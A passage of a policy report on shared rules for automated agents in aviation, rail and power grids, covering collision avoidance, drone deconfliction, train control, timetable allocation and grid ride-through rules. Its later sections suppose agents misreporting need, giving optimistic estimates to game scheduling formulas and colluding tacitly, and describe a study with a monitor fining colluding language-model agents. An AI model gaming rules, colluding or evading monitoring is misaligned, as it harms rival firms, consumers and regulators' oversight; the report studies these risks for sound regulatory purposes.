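A situation, or state *s*, includes the aircraft's vertical separation, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any instruction already in force. The cost of a near collision is very high, while an alert, a stronger instruction or a reversal costs much less. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it knows which states count as a near collision, and works back one second at a time. For each state it solves

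*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

Here *a* is a possible instruction, or no instruction, and *c* is its immediate cost. For each state *s*′ that could follow a second later, the sum adds that state's lowest expected cost multiplied by its probability *p*. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late and for other aircraft that change course.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If an alert now would leave a one-in-10,000 chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. If waiting would leave a one-in-500 chance, even allowing for a later alert, its expected penalty is 20, so the system should alert now. If waiting would leave only a one-in-5,000 chance, its expected penalty is 2, and an alert now would be a nuisance.

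The results go into a table that the aircraft carries. In flight, the computer estimates which states the aircraft could be in and looks up a penalty score for each instruction in those states. It weights the scores by the probability of each state, adjusts them for factors such as coordination with the other aircraft, and issues the instruction with the lowest total. The logic of ACAS X is therefore fixed once installed, although no engineer wrote the individual table entries.

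A fixed table is easier to certify than an agent that keeps learning. A regulator can run the exact table that airlines will install through millions of simulated encounters, and the results remain valid because the table does not change. Researchers can also check its entries mathematically. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins did this with an early version and found situations in which its advice was not safe under their model, early enough for the designers to correct it.

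If an agent learned from each flight, those tests would apply only to the version tested. Two airlines' copies would also learn from different routes and pilots, so they might come to issue instructions at different moments or expect different behaviour from each other, even if both still obeyed the coordination message. A regulator would have to test each copy repeatedly and test many pairs of copies together.

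Learning before approval creates fewer problems. Developers could train a neural network, freeze it and put it through the same simulations as a table. The network would be harder to check completely, because it responds to a continuous range of inputs instead of listing its answers. But a table can be no better than the assumptions about pilots and aircraft that went into it.

Regulators have added ACAS X to the existing legal chain. According to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, ICAO's council adopted the necessary changes in March 2022, and they became applicable that November. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, has been allowed in European airspace since March 2025. Airlines can now choose between two quite different decision methods because the regulator has checked both and they use compatible coordination messages.

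### How competing drone firms share the sky

Controllers do not separate most small drones, and a pilot who can't see the drone can't watch for traffic near it. Operators depend instead on *strategic deconfliction*, comparing planned flights before take-off and adjusting any that conflict. In July 2024, the FAA allowed two rival delivery firms, Wing and Zipline, to fly beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace near Dallas using automated services to do this.

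F3548, a standard from ASTM International, sets out how the services compare plans. An operator's service describes each flight as one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times. It uses a shared directory to find which other services have plans nearby, fetches the details directly from those services, and checks whether any blocks overlap in both space and time. If they do, the operator normally has to change its route or departure time. To register the plan, the service must prove that it has the latest version of every relevant plan. If a rival has just registered a relevant plan, the directory rejects the request and the service has to check again.

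The directory does not store the full plans, so firms don't have to give their delivery schedules to a central body. The standard requires the same check whether a dispatcher, a fixed program or a learning agent planned the flight.

The standard lets higher-priority flights displace lower-priority ones, but leaves regulators to decide which flights have priority and whether plans of equal priority may overlap. The EU made both choices in Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 in zones that member states designate as *U-space*. A certified service provider must authorise each flight there. Police, rescue and similar special flights have priority, and among ordinary flights the first to apply gets the airspace. Providers must also exchange information so that two of them do not authorise conflicting flights.

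First come, first served is easy to check, but it rewards operators for reserving early and for longer than they need. Suppose drones can cross a river only through one corridor, one at a time, and each crossing takes two minutes. The corridor could handle 30 flights an hour, but only six if every operator's agent reserves ten minutes to allow for delays. An agent that had learned to maximise its firm's on-time deliveries might well do this, and each of its requests would follow the rule.

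American rules are less settled. In August 2025 the FAA proposed adding two parts to its regulations. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that Part 108 would replace individual waivers with a standard route to approval for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including in busy airspace near airports and over people. Operators would have to connect to an automated data service provider, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*. Part 146 would regulate these providers. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that a provider would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service, such as strategic deconfliction or checking that drones keep to their plans.

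Part 146 would let the FAA directly license the supplier of the shared service, as Europe already does in U-space. Energy regulators mostly lack this power. The Australian Energy Regulator, for example, has to influence bidding software mainly through the battery owners that buy it.

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text may differ from the proposal, so American drone firms do not yet know exactly what rules they will have to follow.

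One reason for caution is that the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a pilot whose aircraft does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights in the busiest controlled airspace. The rationale for the rule is that a drone can avoid only what it can detect. But a pilot may have great difficulty seeing a small drone in time to give way. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, and Ryan reports that US government auditors later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The EU instead requires crewed aircraft that enter U-space outside the control of air traffic services to make themselves electronically visible.

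Comparing flight plans also does little once a drone has strayed from its own. Airliners must carry TCAS II to avoid collisions, but Europe has no equivalent mandate for drones. RTCA published a standard for a small-drone version of ACAS X in December 2022, but EUROCONTROL lists no European counterpart. For now, competing drone firms have common rules for planning flights but not for avoiding an imminent collision.

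### Airline agents outside the common rules

Collision avoidance and drone traffic rules cover agents that direct aircraft in flight or reserve airspace. Airlines also use software to set timetables and repair them after a storm by cancelling flights, swapping aircraft and reassigning crews. Much of this software uses conventional optimisation, though airlines could give more of the work to learning systems or language-model agents. Existing law constrains the results. For instance, airlines must give crews their required rest, and in the United States a licensed dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain for each airline flight. But these duties apply to each airline separately and do not cover how rivals' agents react to one another.

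The FAA has a common rule for dividing scarce airport capacity. If a storm cuts arrivals from 60 an hour to 30, traffic managers assign new arrival times to flights broadly in the order of the original schedule. An airline can then cancel a flight and use its slot for another of its flights. Under earlier practice, an airline that reported a cancellation promptly could lose the slot, so it had a reason to delay reporting it. The newer method removed most of that incentive, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent decides which flight to cancel.

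No comparable rule governs the choices that follow. Several airlines' agents might respond to the same congestion forecast by requesting the same detour, which would then become congested. The FAA's SMART system makes this more plausible because it gives airlines a shared picture of the traffic. However, controllers can refuse a route, so the likely harm is delay rather than a collision. There is also little evidence so far that airline agents cause this problem, so regulators have a weaker case for a new rule than FERC had with the Virginia data centres.

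The worst recent failure involved only one airline. In December 2022, Southwest cancelled almost 17,000 flights after a winter storm, partly because its crew-scheduling software and staff could not keep up with the changes. The US Department of Transportation later penalised the airline, mainly for how it had treated passengers, and could do this under consumer protection law without a rule about scheduling software.

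Aviation rules on AI are at an early stage. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, but it imposes no duties on airlines. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly because the EU AI Act leaves most aviation equipment to aviation law. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, with more autonomous systems left for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas, such as flight operations and air traffic management. Both agencies have so far concentrated on whether a single AI system is trustworthy.

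## Finding the legal power over agents on the railways

A train cannot steer and needs permission to move, so its driver, whether a person or a program, controls little more than its speed. The two places where rival firms' agents can affect each other are therefore the track, where trains must keep apart, and the timetable, where operators compete for slots and try to recover from delays. The rules for the track are far stricter than those for the timetable.

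### The American duty to work across railroads

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit another company's freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been texting. Accident investigators had urged railroads for years to install equipment that would stop a train in such a case. Five weeks later, the Rail Safety Improvement Act made the equipment compulsory.

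The equipment, called *positive train control* (PTC), includes an on-board computer that slows or stops a train if it breaks a speed limit or goes beyond where it has permission to run, as the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains. The system must also keep trains out of work zones and stop them from running through a switch in the wrong position. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the requirement covers main lines with regular passenger trains. It also covers the biggest freight railroads' main lines if they carry at least 5 million gross tons a year and chemicals that are toxic to inhale. Together, these lines make up about 60,000 of the network's 140,000 miles.

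The 2008 wording, which govinfo reproduces in its notes to the current law, required each railroad to plan how its system would work with other railroads' trains on its lines. Congress let a host railroad pick its own technology, but a tenant's locomotive had to be able to respond to it.

This took 12 years. FRA's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) warned that most railroads would miss the original deadline at the end of that year, and Congress extended it to 2018, with a possible further extension to 2020. FRA's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that the technology was working on all 57,536 required miles by 29 December 2020. The railroads also said that every host's system worked with its tenants' trains. The Congressional Research Service had identified barriers to market entry as a possible issue for Congress. A newcomer has to buy equipment that works with each host's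 system, so a common rule can also protect the firms already on the line.

PTC uses fixed logic, and the law applies to the railroad no matter who or what drives the train. The FRA doesn't need a new act of Congress for every such rule, because federal law lets it regulate all areas of railroad safety. Like the FAA, it can write the rules itself.

### Europe's common train computer

The EU goes further and standardises the computer on the train through an *interoperability specification*, a binding set of technical requirements that lets different companies' trains and tracks work together. The latest version for signalling is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693*, which took effect on 5 May 2026. The main system it covers is the European Train Control System (ETCS).

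On lines that use the radio version of ETCS, a trackside computer sends each train a *movement authority*, permission to run as far as a certain point, along with details of the track and its speed limits. The on-board computer works out the train's position from beacons between the rails and the distance travelled since the last one. It calculates the highest safe speed at each point ahead and brakes if the train exceeds it. The European Commission standardised these functions so that "every train will react in a predictable way" to the same data. Infrastructure managers have more freedom over their own equipment, provided it does not restrict compliant trains.

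Under the specification's safety target, random failures of the on-board equipment may let a train exceed its speed or distance limits no more than once in a billion hours. If 10,000 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year, the target would allow one such failure every 20 years. It does not cover design mistakes. For those, the Commission relies on a risk assessment, which an independent body must check whenever a company changes the design of ETCS. As with collision avoidance, a version of ETCS that kept learning in service would be hard to fit into this process.

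The rule is less widely shared than it looks. Equipment in service by 28 September 2023 is mostly exempt until its owner upgrades it, and many lines still use older national systems, which remain the responsibility of each country. Even compliant trains and tracks may need extra compatibility checks, because suppliers have implemented the specification in different ways. Britain has had its own version since leaving the EU. According to the UK government's *NTSN command control signalling* (2025), its first issue largely reproduced the EU text that had applied until then.

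### A braking curve in numbers

Suppose a passenger train has permission to run to a marker 100 metres before a junction that a rival's train is crossing. Its emergency brakes take three seconds to work and then reduce its speed by at least 0.7 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = 3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 0.7)

If the distance to the junction falls to *d*, ETCS has to brake. (These figures are illustrative. The real calculation also allows for gradients and errors in the measured position, and the system warns the driver before it intervenes.)

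The table compares this limit with two ways of stopping at the marker. A human driver brakes gently, at 0.4 metres per second every second, while a driving program brakes later and harder, at 0.6, to save time.

| Speed | ETCS brakes at this distance from the junction | Human driver's distance at this speed | Program's distance at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 km/h | 1,544 m | 2,569 m | 1,746 m |
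| 120 km/h | 894 m | 1,489 m | 1,026 m |
| 80 km/h | 419 m | 717 m | 512 m |
| 40 km/h | 122 m | 254 m | 203 m |

Both stay within the limit throughout, so ETCS does not intervene. A learning program might find that braking even later saves a few more seconds. But if the train were still doing 160 km/h at 1,544 metres, ETCS would apply the emergency brakes and stop it before the junction. The formula is the same whoever or whatever is driving, and whatever their reasons.

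The same formula gives a heavy freight train a different curve. If its brakes take ten seconds to work and then slow it by only 0.3 metres per second every second, it needs 1,564 metres to stop from 100 km/h, slightly more than the passenger train needs from 160 km/h. Both trains follow the same rule, though their limits differ. The rule depends on correct braking data for each train, because overstating how well a train brakes would put its limit too close to the junction.

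The curve only limits how fast a train may go. A program that saved energy by approaching the junction slowly would stay within that limit, but it could delay every rival's train behind. ETCS also does not govern all the software on board, and other onboard software shut down some trains during Britain's 2019 power cut.

### Automatic driving under supervision

The European specification already covers software that drives trains, called automatic train operation (ATO), but only up to "Grade of Automation 2". At this grade, the software accelerates and brakes the train while a driver stays in the cab to watch the line and take over if necessary. On ETCS lines, ETCS supervises the software just as it supervises a human driver.

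This split allows looser rules for the driving software. The once-in-a-billion-hours target applies to ETCS, and the specification sets no equivalent for ATO, although companies must still assess the software's risks. ATO is even allowed to exchange data over a public mobile network. A regulator can accept a driving program whose choices are hard to predict if a simpler, separately tested system limits the harm those choices can do.

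The 2026 amendment added a formal reference to a test specification for ATO, according to ERA's *Amendment to the CCS TSI Enters into Force* (2026). Main-line trains without a driver still have no common specification. Such a train would need something to watch the track in the driver's place, because ETCS has no information about a fallen tree or a person on the track unless someone reports it.

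### Wrong speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

A supervised speed limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a failure involving fixed-logic software on a Welsh line that had used ETCS since 2011 as a pilot for the national network.

Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, the trackside computer restarted itself. A train had requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that the computer had since given to another train. The computer was designed to restart when such a conflict occurred. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. During a restart, a second computer was supposed to reload the temporary speed limits. That night it did not reload them, but the signallers' screen showed the limits as in place.

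Four trains ran over the line the next morning without them. The drivers of the first three reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02 a.m. the fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h as it approached a level crossing. Its driver then reported a fault with the display. The limit was there to give people time to see a train coming and get across. Nobody was hurt, but at 80 km/h someone crossing would have had six seconds instead of 16.

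The supplier, Ansaldo STS, meant the signallers' check of the screen to be an independent safeguard. But a single software fault affected both the upload and the screen, so the check could not reveal the error. Network Rail, which owns the line, and an independent safety assessor had reviewed the design documents without noticing the gap. The safety case also drew on papers from another project still in development. That project later made changes that happened to remove the weakness, and neither reviewer knew about these changes.

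An ATO program would probably have done no better than the drivers, because it would have taken its limits from the same faulty data and ETCS would have allowed the higher speed. The drivers at least received weekly notices listing the temporary limits, and one of them eventually noticed a problem. If regulators let software replace that knowledge, they may need to give the software a second source of data that does not pass through the same computer.

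RAIB made five recommendations, including better safety checks on critical software and a process for capturing the data needed to investigate its failures. The supplier had to build a replica of the control centre's system in a French laboratory to find out what had happened. RAIB cannot order anyone to act, so the rail regulator, ORR, was responsible for following up. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports that ORR recorded two of the recommendations as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

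### Who gets a place in the timetable

In the EU, a separate body allocates train paths if the infrastructure manager is not independent enough of a train company. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026) has been in force since June, but most of its new allocation rules apply only to timetables that start on or after 14 December 2030. Until then, managers follow a 2012 directive. ALLRAIL (2026), which represents new passenger operators, welcomed the regulation and said access to capacity was one of the most important barriers its members face.

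Under the new regulation, operators make most requests for the annual timetable nine and a half months before it starts. If two requests conflict, the manager first looks for a compromise and shows the applicants which paths their rivals have asked for. If that fails, it designs alternative timetables and ranks them by criteria such as operators' costs, passengers' time, connections and pollution. For similar services, it must hold an auction or, if the regulator approves, choose a method that gives access to the most applicants.

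Freight operators can also request regular paths one to four months ahead, and any operator can ask for a single train at short notice. The manager handles these requests first come, first served.

Several rules limit what an operator, and so its agent, can do with a path:

- It may not transfer the path to another firm. An operator that does so gets no more capacity in that timetable or the next.
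- The manager must cancel a path if the operator has used it too little over at least a month, unless the reason was non-economic and beyond the operator's control.
- An operator that cancels a path or makes another significant change normally pays a penalty of €1 to €8 per kilometre, multiplied by a factor of between 0.1 and 2. Cancelling one 500-kilometre run could therefore cost between €50 and €8,000.

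These are common rules in the full sense, and they discourage the kind of over-booking that could clog the drone corridor. A rich operator might still think it worth paying €8,000 to keep a rival off a profitable route for a day, but it would lose the path if it did this for long.

In the United States, by contrast, the host railroad usually decides which train goes first, even when one of the trains is its own. Federal law gives Amtrak, the national passenger company, preference over freight on most lines, and the Surface Transportation Board can investigate persistent delays and award damages. The Board does not run a general system for allocating slots among competing freight companies.

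### What a regulator can order on appeal

An EU operator that believes a manager has treated it unfairly can appeal to the national rail regulator. The regulator can uphold a decision on capacity or order the manager to change it. Its orders are binding, and it can also investigate without a complaint. For disputes over penalties for changed paths, the new regulation gives it a month to decide once it has the necessary information.

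These powers are considerable, but they apply mainly to the infrastructure manager. Lawmakers were worried about a monopoly that controls the track and favours some train companies over others, often because it belongs to the same group as the largest of them. The regulation therefore treats operators mostly as possible victims of discrimination. If two operators' agents crowded a third operator out of the timetable while the manager applied its rules evenly, the third would have little to appeal against and might have to bring a competition law case instead.

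### Automated requests and recovery from delay

The regulation requires infrastructure managers to allocate paths through digital tools from the end of 2027, which will make it easier for operators to automate their side of the process too. Its articles on requests, allocation and rescheduling apply equally whether a clerk or a program does the work. They do not require an operator to disclose that software made a request, and they do not limit how many requests it may send.

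A manager would also find it hard to add such conditions itself, because the European Union lets it require only a financial guarantee and evidence that applicants can prepare valid requests. It could perhaps use the evidence requirement to reject software that produces faulty requests, but it could hardly use it to ask how a working program chooses its routes.

The first come, first served rule is the weak point, as it was on the Spanish power exchange, where trading bots allegedly flooded the queue to get ahead. An agent that claimed each cancelled path within a second would beat any human planner, and several such agents could overload the system that receives their requests. Nobody appears to have documented this on a railway, so the case for a rule on such agents is still weak.

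Tacit collusion in the path auctions is also possible in theory, especially as applicants can see each other's requests beforehand. But an annual timetable gives software few chances to learn to collude. By comparison, a program bidding for a battery in Australia can take part in about 105,000 auctions a year.

When trains run late, the infrastructure manager decides which goes first. It must publish its rules, which may set priorities between types of train or use software to minimise a measure such as total minutes of delay. Suppose a freight train and an express reach a junction together. Sending the freight train first would delay the express by eight minutes, while sending the express first would delay the freight train by three. A program that minimises total delay will hold the freight train every time this happens. The program applies the same formula to all firms, but it may keep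 holding the same firms' trains, and a regulator that hears their complaint will have to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

The operators' own agents have less influence here. They can reassign crews or offer to cancel a train, but they cannot move one without permission. They might still learn to exploit the manager's formula. For example, if the formula relied on operators' estimates of when their trains would be ready, an agent rewarded for punctuality could learn to give optimistic estimates. The articles on rescheduling do not address this directly.

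Rail regulators have strong power over movement because every train needs permission to move and a computer can check its speed against a physical limit. No similar limit exists for a fair number of requests or an honest estimate, so someone would first have to define one. The best opportunity to do so is a set of detailed guidelines that Europe's infrastructure managers must adopt by 12 December 2027. Managers may depart from the guidelines if they explain why, but the Commission can replace inadequate guidelines with binding rules. That leaves time to write terms for automated requests before the new system produces its first timetable in 2030.

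## Choosing what the common rule should require

Europe's rail managers have until December 2027 to write their guidelines. Whoever drafts the terms for automated requests will have to decide what to require of the software, which is easy to get wrong. Germany, for example, once endangered the whole European grid by giving hundreds of thousands of solar installations the same instruction, which had seemed reasonable.

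A common rule is needed only for what firms can't do by themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on language-model agents for the Australian government, sorts safeguards by who can apply them. An operator can restrict its own agent's permissions, monitor its messages and hold large commitments until a person approves them. Other safeguards need a framework that the operators share, consisting of the infrastructure through which their agents act and an agreement that binds the firms.

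Reid and colleagues suggest two safeguards against the danger of many agents acting in unison: mandatory delays between a decision and its effect, and automatic pauses when monitoring detects a pattern. Both have to be part of the shared infrastructure, and they list no safeguard against this danger that one operator could apply alone. An operator could monitor its own agent for collusion but profits from not doing so, so they want the agreement to make this monitoring compulsory.

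### Seven forms of rule

Regulators have used or proposed at least seven forms of rule. Each suits a different kind of interaction.

| Form of rule | What it prevents | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range: agents must carry on while conditions stay within set limits | Mass disconnection after a minor disturbance | Tougher equipment | Agents all react just outside the limits |
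| Gradual response | A sudden jump when many agents cross one threshold | Lost output or income during small disturbances | Agents with older settings jump first |
| Random delay | Simultaneous starts and stops | Slower response | The total stays just as large |
| Order of priority | Two agents claiming the same space or making the same move | Somebody waits | Agents exaggerate their claims |
| Limit on speed or volume | Overload and overshoot | Unused capacity | The total grows with the number of agents |
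| Limit on shared information | Agents tracking and matching their rivals | Less efficient decisions | Agents work out the information from prices |
| Human approval | Fast feedback between agents | Staff and time | People approve more than they can check |

### The 50.2 Hz problem

From 2005 or 2006, German rules required generators on low-voltage lines, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This made sense because some generators should reduce their output when there is too much supply. An abnormal frequency can also mean that a local network has broken away from the main grid, and panels that keep feeding it could electrocute a repair crew.

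At the time solar power was negligible. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of it, roughly 70 per cent on low-voltage lines, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites an Ecofys study which found that about 9 GW could shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz in sunny weather. Döring later gave a worst case of 14 GW. The European grid's reserves could cover a sudden loss of only 3 GW. The trigger was realistic, since Germany had already reached that frequency during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European disturbance in 2006.

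Suppose panels with the old setting are producing 9 GW when a fault leaves the grid with 2 GW too much supply and the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz. The panels all switch off, turning the 2 GW surplus into a 7 GW shortage, more than twice what the reserves can cover, and the frequency plunges. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013), a study by Europe's transmission companies, found that if such plants across the continent were running at maximum output, the first round of automatic power cuts would not stop the collapse.

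The newer German standard uses a gradual response instead. Above 50.2 Hz, a panel reduces its output by 40 per cent for each further hertz. If *f* is the frequency, the 9 GW of panels together cut

*R* = 9 × 0.4 × (*f* − 50.2) gigawatts

The frequency would have to rise to about 50.76 Hz for the panels alone to remove the 2 GW surplus. In reality it would stop rising sooner, because other power plants also respond. The panels never cut their output by more than the amount set for the current frequency, so they can't turn the surplus into a large shortage.

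Many older inverters could not follow such a curve, so the government gave them staggered cut-off points. The table shows how much of the 9 GW would switch off under each rule, assuming that all the panels followed it and that the staggered points were spread evenly over the 16 permitted values.

| Frequency | Single cut-off | Gradual reduction | Staggered cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9.0 GW | 0 | 0 |
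| 50.3 Hz | 9.0 GW | 0.4 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 50.4 Hz | 9.0 GW | 0.7 GW | 2.3 GW |
| 50.6 Hz | 9.0 GW | 1.4 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9.0 GW | 2.9 GW | 9.0 GW |

Staggered cut-offs eliminate the 2 GW surplus by the time the frequency reaches 50.4 Hz and leave a shortage of only about 0.25 GW. Each inverter still switches off completely, but the fleet behaves almost as if it followed a curve.

### Repairing a rule after the fact

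New panels had to follow the gradual rule from January 2012. For existing panels, an ordinance took effect that July. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012) covers most low-voltage installations above 10 kilowatts that started up between September 2005 and the end of 2011. Local network companies had to apply the newer standard's curve to these installations. If that meant replacing the inverter, they could use an older, simpler curve, or a staggered cut-off if that was also impossible. If even the cut-off required a new inverter, they could leave the installation unchanged.

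The transmission companies told the local ones which cut-off to give each inverter, so that the cut-offs would be spread evenly across the capacity in each zone. An inverter with a staggered cut-off also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to stop it from switching on and off repeatedly.

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the German grid standards body FNN, warned that technicians would have to visit most sites, because remote updates were often possible only at much larger plants. It estimated that the retrofit would cost €65 million to €175 million and proceed at 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month. Döring put the number of installations at about 400,000. Retrofitting them all would take at least three years at that pace, but the ordinance allowed less than two and a half. pv magazine (2014) reported that Germany had retrofitted 200,000 by August 2014. The need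 to coordinate network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers had caused delays.

In a later study for the ministry, *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) found that the work was finished but its result was uncertain. They estimated that 2.65 to 3.35 GW could still drop out at the critical frequency, against a European target for Germany of 3.16 GW. Several other countries had hardly begun. For their simulations of the European grid, the researchers expected that the gradual curve would not take effect, because so much old equipment would switch off at 50.2 Hz that the frequency would fall first. A minority of agents on an old rule can therefore stop a better rule from working, even when all the others follow it.

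Many German generators were also set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz. At that frequency the grid is already short of power, so disconnecting generators worsens the shortage from the start. The ministry counted 27 GW of such plants, and a second retrofit programme began in 2015.

These devices all used fixed logic. A regulator could make the same mistake with learning agents by requiring every battery to stop charging above a set price.

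### Staying connected in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, has chosen a permitted range for data centres and crypto mines. The state utility commission approved the rules on 9 July, and they took effect on 1 August, according to ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). The main rule is NOGRR282.

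A site must stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it moves beyond that but stays between 57.5 and 63 Hz. For voltage, ERCOT's *Board Priority* (2026), the commission's report on the rule, sets these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a multiple of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No limit |
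| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its demand while the voltage is below 0.8, but it must return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 0.9. A site that switches to its own backup supply must begin to return within a quarter of a second and reach 90 per cent within half a second. In Virginia in July 2026, by contrast, customers took up to half an hour to return.

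These values would have covered the Virginia disturbance of 2024, which had six dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted at most 66 milliseconds, well under the shortest limit in the table. ERCOT's advisory committee endorsed a version of the rule in April, and its board later adopted that version with one small correction. It also bans sites from leaving just because they have counted a certain number of dips. Equipment that can't work without a counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.

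High voltage is less well covered. Until 2028, a site may disconnect if the voltage stays above 1.08 times normal for five seconds and threatens sensitive equipment. This exception could matter because high voltage set off the second wave in Virginia in 2026.

A permitted range can also recreate the German problem at its limit. If the voltage fell to 30 per cent of normal for 0.16 seconds, every site in the area would be free to disconnect at once. ERCOT reduces this risk by requiring protective equipment to keep sites connected for as long as it safely can, so sites with different equipment should disconnect at different points. ERCOT's rule also never requires a site to disconnect at the limit, whereas the old German rule did.

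The rule mostly exempts sites that were running by 14 November 2025, though ERCOT may sometimes ask them to cut their use. It also lets a site cut its demand if it has sold the grid a service that requires this. A power management agent can still respond to a frequency drop if its owner has contracted to do so.

The price of compliance is disputed. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, said members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100 MW site (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The council opposed the rule, so its estimate may be high. Henry says a NERC working group nevertheless wants to use the Texas values as a baseline for the rest of the country. Henry adds that large loads must not return so quickly that they cause a new disturbance.

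### A random delay for car chargers

Britain's rule for car chargers deals with a predictable trigger, the end of peak hours. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, so drivers who avoid the peak may all start charging at 10 p.m.

One million 7-kilowatt chargers would add 7,000 MW at that moment, far more than the load that Virginia lost in 2026. By default, each charger instead waits a random time of up to 600 seconds. Demand then rises by 7,000 ÷ 600, or about 12 MW a second, which power plants can follow much more easily. With this many chargers the rise is nearly steady, because about 1,667 start in a typical second and that number rarely varies by more than 5 per cent.

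A charger must also support a longer delay of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. With a maximum of 1,800 seconds, the rise would slow to about 4 MW a second.

The rule barely affects drivers, since a car parked overnight loses five minutes on average. But the full 7,000 MW is still there after ten minutes, so a delay does not protect a street's transformer from overload, nor does it help with a voltage dip that lasts a twentieth of a second.

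The largest gap is that an aggregator's agent could switch a million chargers in the same second by using a demand-response signal, a request to change consumption to help the grid. According to ev.energy, which sells charging software, the delay does not apply when a charger responds to such a signal. This exemption is sensible because a slow response would help the grid less. But it means that the delay on each device needs a companion rule that limits how fast one firm may switch its whole fleet.

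### Priorities, limits and approvals

An order of priority works best when agents can't influence their own place in it. The collision avoidance computers on two aircraft break a tie using the aircraft's transponder addresses, which states issue and airlines can't change in flight. Rankings based on need or urgency are weaker because, as Reid and colleagues warn, an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need.

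Speed limits are simplest when they depend only on one agent's situation. A train's safe speed depends on its brakes and the track ahead, however many other trains are running. Most limits on a grid also have to account for other agents. If every battery may change its output by 20 MW a minute, ten batteries can together change output by 200 MW a minute, and a hundred by 2,000 MW. The regulator has to tighten the limit as the number of batteries grows, or set a total and divide it among rival firms. If it divides a total, any share a firm doesn't use is wasted unless the firm can transfer it to another firm.

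Reid and colleagues also propose slowing all agents automatically when their total use of a resource passes a threshold, and keeping that threshold secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy would be awkward for a regulator, because operators are entitled to know what a binding rule requires of them. An agent that hit the threshold often enough could also learn where it was.

Limits on shared information, such as those Australian officials have proposed for battery data, can't stop firms from seeing their competitors' prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. The stations post their prices on roadside signs, and in local markets with two or three stations, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent even though the programs had no way to communicate.

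Human approval is the most intuitive safeguard but often the least practical. A trader responsible for 20 batteries in Australia's five-minute market would have 15 seconds to check each decision, and a data centre's backup system acts before anyone could read a message. Even a trader with enough time sees only one firm's plan, which may look harmless but cause problems if several rivals do the same. Approval suits actions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse, such as shutting down a power plant or giving up a train path for the season.

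### Banning collusion in writing and with fines

A regulator might hope to avoid this engineering by forbidding the harmful result. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works with language-model agents. In a simulation of what economists call Cournot competition, two firms chose each round how much of two goods to produce, and their total output set the price. Firms in such a market can collude without talking if each specialises in one good and leaves the other to its rival.

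The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. That program used fixed thresholds and no language model. The researchers ran each condition 90 times with six pairings of three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

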